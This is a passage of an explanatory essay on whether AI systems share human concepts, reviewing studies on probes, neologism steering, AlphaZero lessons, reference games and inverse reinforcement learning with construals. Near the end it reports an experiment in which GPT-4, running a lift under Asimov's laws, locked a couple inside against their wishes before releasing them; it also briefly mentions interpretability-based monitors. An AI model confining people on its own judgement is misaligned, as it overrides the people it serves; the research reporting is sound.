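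We can learn more about concepts from a smaller group of errors, the 8 per cent of wrong answers in which the model solved a familiar version of the problem or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the condition that made that answer correct. Like the classifier that used snow to identify wolves, the model relied on something that usually accompanies the right answer.

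Models do at least as well as people on some visual questions. When *FlowBench* (2026) tested whether objects in a scene are near each other, GPT-6 Astra was right 86 per cent of the time and people 71 per cent. On simpler questions, such as which of two objects is closer, the figures were 94 and 87 per cent. These comparisons are rough because people and models answered different selections of questions.

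### Looking for human concepts inside a model

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to recognise a concept from a model's internal state. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the numbers in the state. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the concept as present. Training adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match labels people supplied.

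Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used probes on a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They looked for six concepts that experts use to describe positions, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. In the early layers, their best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's concepts are human-like in the early layers and drift towards "alien" ones in the layers closer to its choice of move.

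There are more ordinary explanations. The early layers are close to the raw description of the board, so a probe could learn to recognise control of the centre from the positions of the pieces, even if the network doesn't have the concept. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from the board alone. The last layers only have to produce a move, so they can discard whatever no longer affects the choice. Human players may also stop thinking about the rest of the position once they have chosen a move.

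The most flexible of the three kinds of probe, which could use the network's whole state at a given layer, generally did worst. Because it had more information, it should have done at least as well as the others if given enough examples. Its poor results suggest that the researchers had too few labelled positions to train it, and that low accuracy in the deep layers doesn't prove that the concepts are no longer represented there.

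Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent when the researchers applied a probe trained on ordinary positions to the new ones. They take this as a sign that the network memorised patterns and didn't understand principles. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, which supports their interpretation. But the probe was trained only on ordinary positions, so some of the drop may reflect what the probe memorised.

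Even a perfect probe would not show that a model *uses* a concept. Suppose a route planner's internal state contains just two numbers, the crimes reported on a street and the number of its street lamps, and its choice of route depends only on the first. A probe could recover the concept "well lit" perfectly from the second number, yet doubling the lamps would never change a route. Of the three senses of sharing, a successful probe shows only that translation is possible, at least for the cases tested. It doesn't show that the model classifies cases or organises its concepts as people do. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change its internal state and see how its behaviour changes, as they did in the Othello and rhyme experiments.

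Probes find only what researchers already have labels for. Other researchers study a network's individual units, or neurons, and try to work out what each one responds to. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the standard view that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers likewise found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

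These findings make it more likely that people can understand the parts of a network, but a neuron with one job needn't correspond to one human concept. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam discusses vision models that represent the concept of a rabbit across several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Each part might be easy to describe, but none is the whole concept of a rabbit. A neuron's single job can also differ somewhat from the label people give it, as is probably true of the "sentiment neuron".

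Researchers can translate a model's internal activity into English without choosing the labels in advance. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, but translation into text was proving tractable. Anthropic's working monitors already use such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools describe every state in English, including any that English describes badly, so fluent descriptions alone can't show that a model has only human concepts.

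### Does agreement grow with capability?

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models, with up to 42 billion parameters, to see which features went with human-like judgements. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The questions used the names of 128 objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". The researchers used each model's answers to build a map that placed similar objects close together. They rotated and rescaled this map to fit one based on people's answers, and measured how well the two matched.

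Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and agreement, but they also tended to differ from small models in their design and training. When Studdiford and colleagues accounted for these differences, size no longer contributed significantly. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Some of its effect may come from teaching models to answer the question properly, without changing their concepts. Instruction tuning also had the strongest effect when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

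Capability still seems to matter up to a point. Models that did better on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning also agreed more with people, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.74. The relationship was weaker among the most capable models. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models did, although it scored much higher on one of the tests. FastText, a far smaller and simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, came surprisingly close to people.

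Evidence from brain scans is also mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with brain activity. Several found that larger models predicted the activity better, and the reviewers conclude that agreement tends to grow with scale. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. As with comparisons between models, longer lists of numbers can raise a score without any learning. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

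The strongest evidence is for agreement between models and people on which category an everyday object belongs to. They agree less about which members are typical and how broad categories relate, and models trained mainly on text lack part of what people learn through the senses. Weak models' concepts moved closer to human ones as the models became more capable, but among stronger models, training seems to matter more than size. The retrained vision models also suggest this. Instructions are more likely to go wrong over words like "safe", but most of these tests cover things like lions and banjos.

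## Can people and AI systems build common concepts by interacting?

Tests with lions and banjos compare concepts that people and models acquired separately. Rane and colleagues argue that shared concepts have to be built. If so, it matters more whether people and models develop more similar concepts by playing, teaching or talking together. Researchers have studied this with invented languages, new words for language models, chess lessons from a machine and ordinary conversation.

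### An invented language

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and a language model communicate in a language new to both. Its words named 27 pictures, one for every combination of three shapes, three colours and three amounts. The starting words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", had no structure, so no part of a word stood for a colour or a number. Fifteen pairs of people used the language together, and another 15 people each used it with the open model Llama 3 70B. The researchers compared both groups with 15 pairs of models from an earlier study.

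Players first learned words for 15 of the pictures. People studied them on a screen, while the model's prompt listed a text description of each picture, for example shape 2, colour orange, amount 1. They then played a game in which, on each turn, the speaker saw one picture and typed a word for it, and the listener tried to pick that picture out of four. The partners kept swapping roles, so each named all 15 pictures in a round of 30 turns. They played four rounds and could change the words as they went. Afterwards each player named all 27 pictures, including 12 they had never learned a word for.

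| | Two people | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses (chance is 25%) | 52% in the first round, 80% in the last | 66% | Reliable from the first round, with no later improvement |
| Different words, as a share of all words given | 84% | Closer to two people | 62% |
| Length of words | Shorter | Closer to two people | Longer |
| Order of the parts within a word | Somewhat flexible | Closer to two people | More fixed |

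Pairs of one person and one model improved from round to round but finished below pairs of two people and pairs of two models. Two models typically had only about 17 different words for the 27 pictures, compared with about 23 for two people. The models could still succeed because the listener chose from only four pictures, and a word that stood for two pictures caused no confusion if only one of them was shown.

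Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner, because the mixed pairs' finished languages resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs. They do not trace which partner adopted the other's words. Memory may explain part of the resemblance. The model always had its list of words, but after studying, people in the human pairs could reproduce only 10 per cent of the words exactly, so they had to invent replacements, and they brought human habits to the task.

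All three kinds of pair did better when similar pictures had similar words, for instance when the words for all green pictures shared a syllable. But the players had the categories behind those syllables from the start, since the people could see shape, colour and amount, and the model's list named all three in English. They only had to agree on what to call a combination of these properties. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a person and a model can build shared words, but much weaker evidence that they can build a new shared concept. Its result would help the woman of eighty only if her navigation assistant already recorded paving and lighting and the two of them just needed a name for streets that had both.

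Learning the same vocabulary does not guarantee that two models can use it to communicate. *Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025) reports that a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, learned the vocabulary about as well as Llama did, yet pairs of these models could not reliably beat chance in the game. Kouwenhoven also suggests that the successful models may have taken a shortcut by using coincidences among the four pictures that people would not notice.

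### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to give people and machines new words starts from a concept for which someone wants a name. In their follow-up experiments, Hewitt and colleagues taught Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B words for seven kinds of answer: long, short, single-sentence, flattering, incorrect, unwilling to help, and full of the word "like". They taught each word in four steps:

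1. They took 700 questions and had a stronger model write three sample answers to each, all with the desired quality.
2. They added a word to Gemma's vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an unrelated existing word, such as "accurate", as a starting point.
3. They ended every question with a request for that kind of answer, using the new word.
4. They adjusted the new embedding until the sample answers became more likely, both in themselves and compared with Gemma's usual answers. Every other number in the model stayed as it was.

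To measure success, they calculated how far the word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the sample answers:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the sample answers − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence samples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across all seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of their gaps. Six closed at least 95 per cent, but the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

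Because the rest of the network never changes, a new word can only call up something the network can already do. Gemma could flatter and be brief before anyone gave it a word for either. So the method is better at giving people a way to call up a concept the model already has than at teaching the model a new one.

Another experiment used a quality that no English word names. An answer counted as "likely" if the larger model Gemini gave it a clearly higher probability than it gave a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt used a new word for this quality, and 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a concept that originated in a machine, but the concept passed only from Gemini to Gemma. Nobody tested whether a person could learn to recognise a "likely" answer.

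### What the model says a word means

Gemma could also describe its new words, although its training had included no descriptions. It described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check these descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put each one in the prompt in place of the word and tested whether Gemma behaved the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. To get fuller descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini condense the replies into one instruction.

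These long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, but the test measures a description's effect, not its accuracy. For example, the instruction for incorrect answers called for unhelpful replies, sentences cut short or random characters, although the sample answers were only wrong. It still scored 127 per cent, meaning that it made Gemma's answers worse than the samples. The condensing step is also open to doubt because Gemini had access to Gemma's writing style as well as its claims. The researchers suspect that Gemini identified the overuse of "like" from the writing itself.

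Single-word synonyms did less well. Even the best one for each concept closed only 39 per cent of the gap on average. The most surprising synonym was "lack", which came from an informal early trial with a word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe contained little more than the names of three ingredients. The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

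Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym* because it changes a model's behaviour in the same way as another word, although people see no link between their meanings. "Record", another suggested synonym for the single-sentence word, had no effect, so not every odd word works. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar training. Still, the case shows that a person and a model can both use an ordinary English word fluently while it has an extra meaning for only one of them.

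Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect where a word's training began rather than what the word did after training. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word that made Gemma overuse "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025) compared two ways to steer Mistral 7B, new words and fine-tuning, which changes numbers inside the model itself. It tested two concepts, answers under 50 words and answers suitable for young children. Another AI model scored the answers for young children from 1 to 10.

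| Method | Average length of "short" answers | Suitability for children |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 303 words | 3.0 |
| New word | 53 words | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 346 words (median 76) | 5.7 |
| Plain instruction in English | 55 words | 6.9 |
| Both new words at once | 82 words | 4.1 |
| Sample answers | 41 words | 7.5 |

The new words did better than fine-tuning and needed only 4,096 trained numbers each instead of 3.4 million. The comparison favors the new words, though, because the researchers did not look for the best way to fine-tune, and the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. The plain instruction, which needed no training, matched the new word on length and did better on suitability for children, as one would expect for concepts that English already expresses well. The two new words also combined poorly, which matters because combining words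 is one of the main reasons for having them.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In those experiments, the machine was the learner. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero that no human had named. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without being given human ideas about good play.

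The researchers first had to find a concept without knowing what to look for. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, like those of a probe, that turns any internal state into a score. AlphaZero's own choices took the place of human labels. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it had considered and rejected, and searched for weights w such that

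w · z⁺ₜ ≥ w · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the internal state on the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is the state on a rejected one, and the dot stands for the weighted total that a probe computes. If AlphaZero chose a plan because it made the pieces more active, then weights that measure activity would satisfy this condition. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured solutions in which most weights were zero, to keep each concept simple.

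They ran the search on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had an expected score of about 68 per cent against the weaker one, so these positions were likely to involve things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or familiar, so the researchers used two filters to remove them. The first tested *teachability*. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on randomly chosen positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

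The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's internal states as it processed its own games and games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2 per cent of the original candidates. Concepts that passed left little trace in human games, but some people might still have them.

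One surviving concept involves a bishop move that looks pointless. AlphaZero attacks with the bishop, Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached in one move. But the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. A grandmaster shown the position moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop ended up.

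### How much the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
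|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. The last figure may be a misprint, because Schut and colleagues give this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the score as 44 per cent, which also fits 7 out of 16.

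The main paper describes no control group of players, such as grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions or simply tried a second set of puzzles. When the researchers taught a machine, they did compare lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. Without a similar comparison for players, it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned a particular concept or got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, but they think this is less likely for players who look for such moves every day.

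The gain could also be due to luck. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only 12 puzzles a player could easily get a harder first set. The player who gained the most had started with no correct answers, so their score could not fall. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for results this mixed, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

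The players' comments suggest that they learned something specific. The grandmaster who had moved the bishop without first provoking the pawn recognised afterwards why provoking it was clever, and went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test and then played something else, which suggests that they had grasped the idea but didn't yet trust it. On another concept, in which AlphaZero values space over material, one player found the right move before the lesson but rejected the right move afterwards.

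If the gains are real, people can learn at least part of some machine concepts from examples alone. The researchers had trouble putting these concepts into words, and the lessons used no words, so the result also weakens the case that people need a new vocabulary to learn them. But the learners were among the best players in the world, and they and the machine already shared the game's board, rules and aim.

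### Naming strange shapes together

Most people will meet AI systems in conversation, without specially trained words or selected puzzles. To study how conversation partners come to share a way of seeing things, psychologists give them objects that have no ordinary names. One partner describes an abstract figure, and the other tries to find it among several. Over repeated rounds, a long description turns into a label such as "the ice skater". Researchers call the partners' temporary agreement about how to view and name a thing a *conceptual pact*.

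*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) studied 163 pairs of people and found that the pacts partners make about some figures carry over to figures they have never discussed. Such a pact groups cases together, so it behaves like a small shared concept.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair took turns describing ten human-like figures and went through the set five times. The researchers measured how often the listener chose correctly, how long the descriptions were, and how much successive descriptions of the same figure overlapped, calculated as the number of words in both descriptions divided by the number in either.

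| Pair | Correct choices, first to last set | Words per description | Overlap by the last set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | From 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the last set | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | From 58 to 56 | About twice that of two people |

Pairs of people did well, as did GPT-5 paired with itself, but mixed pairs did worse than both. People mostly said what a figure looked like, while GPT-5 tended to list its triangles and angles. Speakers kept closer to their previous wording when it had worked, except when GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person. People also adjusted to GPT-5 by writing it longer messages than they wrote to one another, but this didn't help.

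In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its messages as the game went on. Its partners then believed it was human 59 per cent of the time, and messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of two people. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see, as well as a similar style. This is plausible because "leaping dancer" helps only a listener who also sees a dancer. It also fits the earlier finding that models can match people's categories but differ from people on which things are similar.

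### Agreement without a shared history

High overlap between two copies of a model doesn't prove that they built anything together, because they might have described a figure in the same words without ever interacting. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by forming artificial pairs. They matched players from different real pairs who had described the same figure at a similar stage of the game, then compared their wording.

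Among people, real partners shared more words than artificially paired ones, and the difference grew as the game went on. Among GPT-5 agents, overlap was close to the maximum for both kinds of pair, with no statistically significant difference between them. The agents chose the right figure about 95 per cent of the time, but they used long descriptions that any copy of GPT-5 would have given.

Jones and colleagues had argued that their GPT-5 pairs were forming real conventions, because accuracy started low and then rose steeply. The two results are compatible if each copy learned from feedback which description went with which figure but learned nothing about its partner. That would also explain why the method fails with a person, who doesn't describe things the way GPT-5 does.

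In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), partners could discuss each object freely. One described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to put matching pictures in the same order, over four rounds. When both partners were people, accuracy rose from 80 per cent to over 90. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket after trying several other descriptions. When GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions to a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points a round.

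Problems other than failing to agree on names contributed to that fall. GPT-5.2 sometimes lost track and described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had also switched off its extended reasoning to get quick replies, and it could not look back at pictures from earlier rounds. In a few trials with reasoning switched on, pairs of models mostly stayed above 90 per cent.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gave the models the earlier pictures, and accuracy was high throughout. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 played with one of two sets of instructions. Pairs asked to be informative but concise kept using hundreds of words a round. Others were told explicitly to shorten their descriptions each time, and with this instruction GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket by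 the fifth round, with 97.5 per cent correct.

The models can therefore produce short, stable names, but they don't work out for themselves that a shared history makes such names possible. Zeng and colleagues caution that the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and that both players were always copies of the same model. Training may achieve more than instructions do. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) rewarded a model for being understood and for keeping its messages short. Jones and colleagues report that conventions then emerged with human listeners, though the model always did the describing and never had to learn a person's terms.

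### Asking and repairing

Conversation partners can safely use a short name only if they notice when it is misunderstood. In Clark and Brennan's account, listeners give evidence of understanding and speakers repair what went wrong, so a model must ask for clarification at the right times to share a concept with its user. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten language models on ambiguous requests over several turns. The models tended to answer too early instead of asking, handled vague or contradictory replies poorly, and got worse as the conversation went on. A system that split the decision to ask or answer into separate steps, such as tracking what was still unclear and planning the next question, did considerably better.

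In the basket game, GPT-5.2 seemed to have the opposite problem. Its instructions suggested confirming when necessary, but it confirmed constantly, often repeating a whole description back to its partner. When two models played together, they sometimes appeared to clear up a misunderstanding, but the model placing the baskets still placed the wrong one. Some people who asked GPT-5.2 to clarify a description seemed to decide that asking was no use and gave up. Zeng and colleagues also cite an analysis of real conversation logs by Shaikh and colleagues, in which language models checked understanding on their own initiative far less often than people did.

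In both patterns, the model's questions have little to do with what its partner has understood. A user who sees many confirmations may reasonably think that they and the model have agreed on a meaning, when the model has only repeated the words.

When a person and a model do converge, it may be because the person adapts to the model. In a puzzle experiment with GPT-4.1 by Poelitz and colleagues, summarised by Zeng and colleagues, people adopted the model's expressions more often than it adopted theirs. GPT-4.1 also failed to revise its assumptions after corrections. With the invented language, the model seemed to adapt to the person instead, but its prompt included an up-to-date list of words and a record of which had worked, so the researchers had done much of the tracking that conversation partners normally do themselves.

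### What lasts

People can remember a name they settled on with a partner, but a conversation doesn't change the numbers inside a language model. The follow-up by Zeng and colleagues explains that a model has access to earlier rounds only through its prompt. If the next conversation starts with an empty prompt, the model has no record of the agreement. Developers can save a transcript or notes and supply them again, but none of these experiments tested whether a person and a model could still use their shared terms in a later session.

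A trained word lasts longer, because developers can store its embedding and use it in any conversation with the same model. Other models have different embeddings, so they would generally have to learn the word from scratch. In the chess study, the grandmasters had to remember the concepts themselves, and Schut and colleagues report no later test of whether they did.

This leaves a person and a model with different records of the same conversation. Suppose the woman of eighty has an assistant that does store data on paving, and on Monday she tells it that a safe street is one where she won't trip. On Tuesday she asks for a safe route and expects it to remember. If nobody saved her explanation, the assistant will judge safety by the number of crimes again, and its reply may sound just as confident as it did on Monday.

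## How a mismatch of concepts makes instructions and inferred goals go wrong

An AI system follows an instruction using its own version of the concept the speaker had in mind. The two versions usually agree on familiar cases, so neither side has reason to suspect a difference until a new case reveals one. The mismatch may exist from the start or appear later, for instance during an ontological crisis. It may also go unnoticed in a machine-only synonym, a word such as "lack" that a system, but not a person, treats as equivalent to another. Testing can't rule out a mismatch, because people can't foresee every situation a system will meet. McKinlay and colleagues call this problem *unforeseen instantiation*, a name they borrow from Yudkowsky.

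### Why searching makes a small mismatch worse

Suppose the navigation assistant compares 100 routes home for the eighty-year-old woman and scores each for safety out of 100. Its scores for 98 of them match the ones she would give, and none of those is above 90. The other two routes run down deserted lanes with broken paving, where nobody has ever reported a crime. The assistant gives both routes 100, but she would give them 10.

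If tested on routes picked at random, the assistant would be right 98 per cent of the time. But it recommends the highest-scoring route, so it sends her down one of the two lanes every time.

If the assistant had scored the lanes too low instead of too high, it would never have recommended them, and she would have lost nothing. A search for the highest score picks out cases that the system overrates and passes over those it underrates.

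A planner that considers more options is also more likely to find one where its concept and the user's differ, even though its concept is no worse than before. If 2 per cent of all routes in a large city are like the two lanes, the chance that a random selection of n routes includes at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2 per cent for a single route, 18 per cent for ten and 87 per cent for a hundred. The wider search does harm only if the disputed routes outscore all the good ones. If the assistant overrated only mediocre routes, and only slightly, it would still choose a good one.

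### Inferring what Alice wants

A system can also learn what people want by watching what they do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it estimates the rewards, or numerical values, that would make a person's actions sensible. The person doesn't have to put a goal into words, but the system has to make assumptions about how the person sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

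In the paper's main example, Alice wants a coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that happens to be unlocked. Alice doesn't know about this route, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows every way through the city will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The standard method uses Bayes' rule. If ζ is the path Alice takes and R is a possible set of rewards, then

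P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer asks how likely someone with those rewards would be to take that path, given how the world really works. Rane and colleagues instead allow for Alice's *construal*, the simplified picture of the situation on which she plans. They write it as T̃ and infer it together with the rewards:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference this makes. Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips in different parts of the city. On two of them, the bakery is behind an unlocked building and she goes for fast food. On the third, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes there. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always picks fast food when she thinks she can't reach the bakery.

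| Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

Assume all four possibilities are equally likely at the start. The standard observer considers only the first two rows and becomes 95 per cent sure that Alice prefers fast food. An observer who considers all four becomes about 91 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

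### How much the mistake can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much value a system can lose by ignoring construals. It depends on the discount, γ, which makes a reward n steps away count γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. It also depends on the mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it. To measure the mismatch, take one action in one situation, add up the differences between the probabilities that the two pictures give to each outcome, and use the largest such sum. Then

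lost value ≤ γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Small misunderstandings are more dangerous in long plans because their effects accumulate. With a discount of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, which means misplacing 5 per cent of the probability, the limit on the loss is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the largest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the loss could be as much as nine tenths of that total. With a discount of 0.5, which makes the distant future matter much less, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 2, or one tenth.

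Rane and colleagues take this limit from earlier work by Viano and colleagues and describe it as tight, meaning that the loss can get that large in some problems. The limit doesn't show what the loss would usually be. It is also uninformative in Alice's case. She thinks there is no chance of getting through a door that always opens, so the mismatch is 2, the highest possible value. The formula then gives a limit of 180, although the loss can't exceed 10. At this discount, the limit is uninformative for any mismatch above about 0.11.

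### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

To see whether such losses occur in practice, Rane and colleagues built a set of mazes based on the story. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks, some of which contained light-blue squares, or notches, that a walker could pass through. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of favourite goal and awareness of the notches, and gave each walker's paths through three mazes to two programs. One program inferred only rewards, and the other inferred rewards and construals together.

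The hard case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but treated every block as solid. This walker reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The rewards-only program inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint program correctly inferred pink. When the walkers understood notches, the two programs did about equally well.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 per cent correctly inferred the walker's preference, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 per cent were right. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the other program's, though each figure is based on only four cases.

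The participants' instructions also explained that notches are hard to see and that a goal might seem out of reach to someone who hadn't noticed them. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are given it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The researchers similarly told the joint program which two construals to consider. They acknowledge that real situations have far too many features for a fixed list like this.

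Suppose the navigation assistant sees the woman of eighty take the long way round by the main road every week and never the short, crime-free lane. It might conclude that she enjoys long walks. Considering her construal would help only if the list of candidates included one with paving, and the assistant has no concept of paving. Joint inference works for Alice because the observer knows everything she knows and more, but it can't supply a concept that the person has and the observer lacks.

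### Does Alice lack a concept or only a fact?

Rane and colleagues present Alice's mistake as a difference in concepts, but in the bakery story she seems to lack only a fact. She knows what doors and locks are, and if someone told her the building was open, she would walk through it. Most of their real-life examples are similar. A driver who starts to merge into a car in the blind spot doesn't want a crash, and people who never apply for financial support may not know that they qualify.

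The mazes fit the claim better. A walker who ignores notches sees the same squares as everyone else but groups the light-blue ones with the walls. The walker therefore sorts the squares differently, though perhaps only temporarily. People leave details out of their plans to save effort, so a walker might have the concept of a notch but not be using it. Someone who had never heard of cycle lanes, by contrast, would lack the concept. Rane and colleagues point out that if this person stood in a cycle lane, an observer who overlooked the missing concept might think they were trying to get hit by a bicycle.

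The mathematics is the same in all these cases, because T̃ records only what Alice expects to happen when she acts. That is enough to infer what she wants, but not to decide how to help her. A single remark can supply a missing fact and a reminder can correct an oversight, but a missing concept takes teaching. The results therefore support a broader conclusion than the paper's title suggests, namely that an observer has to allow for how a person sees the situation, whether the two differ in concepts, facts or attention.

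### One rule, several readings

Developers also write rules for an AI model's behaviour in a long document, often called a constitution or a model specification, and use other models to judge whether the model's answers comply. Those judgements can guide its training, so the judging models' concepts matter as well as its own.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model could interpret "minimize harm" as covering only physical injury or as including emotional and reputational damage. In one of their examples, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. The researchers told it that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown and that a couple, apparently unaware, wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep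 them safe. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

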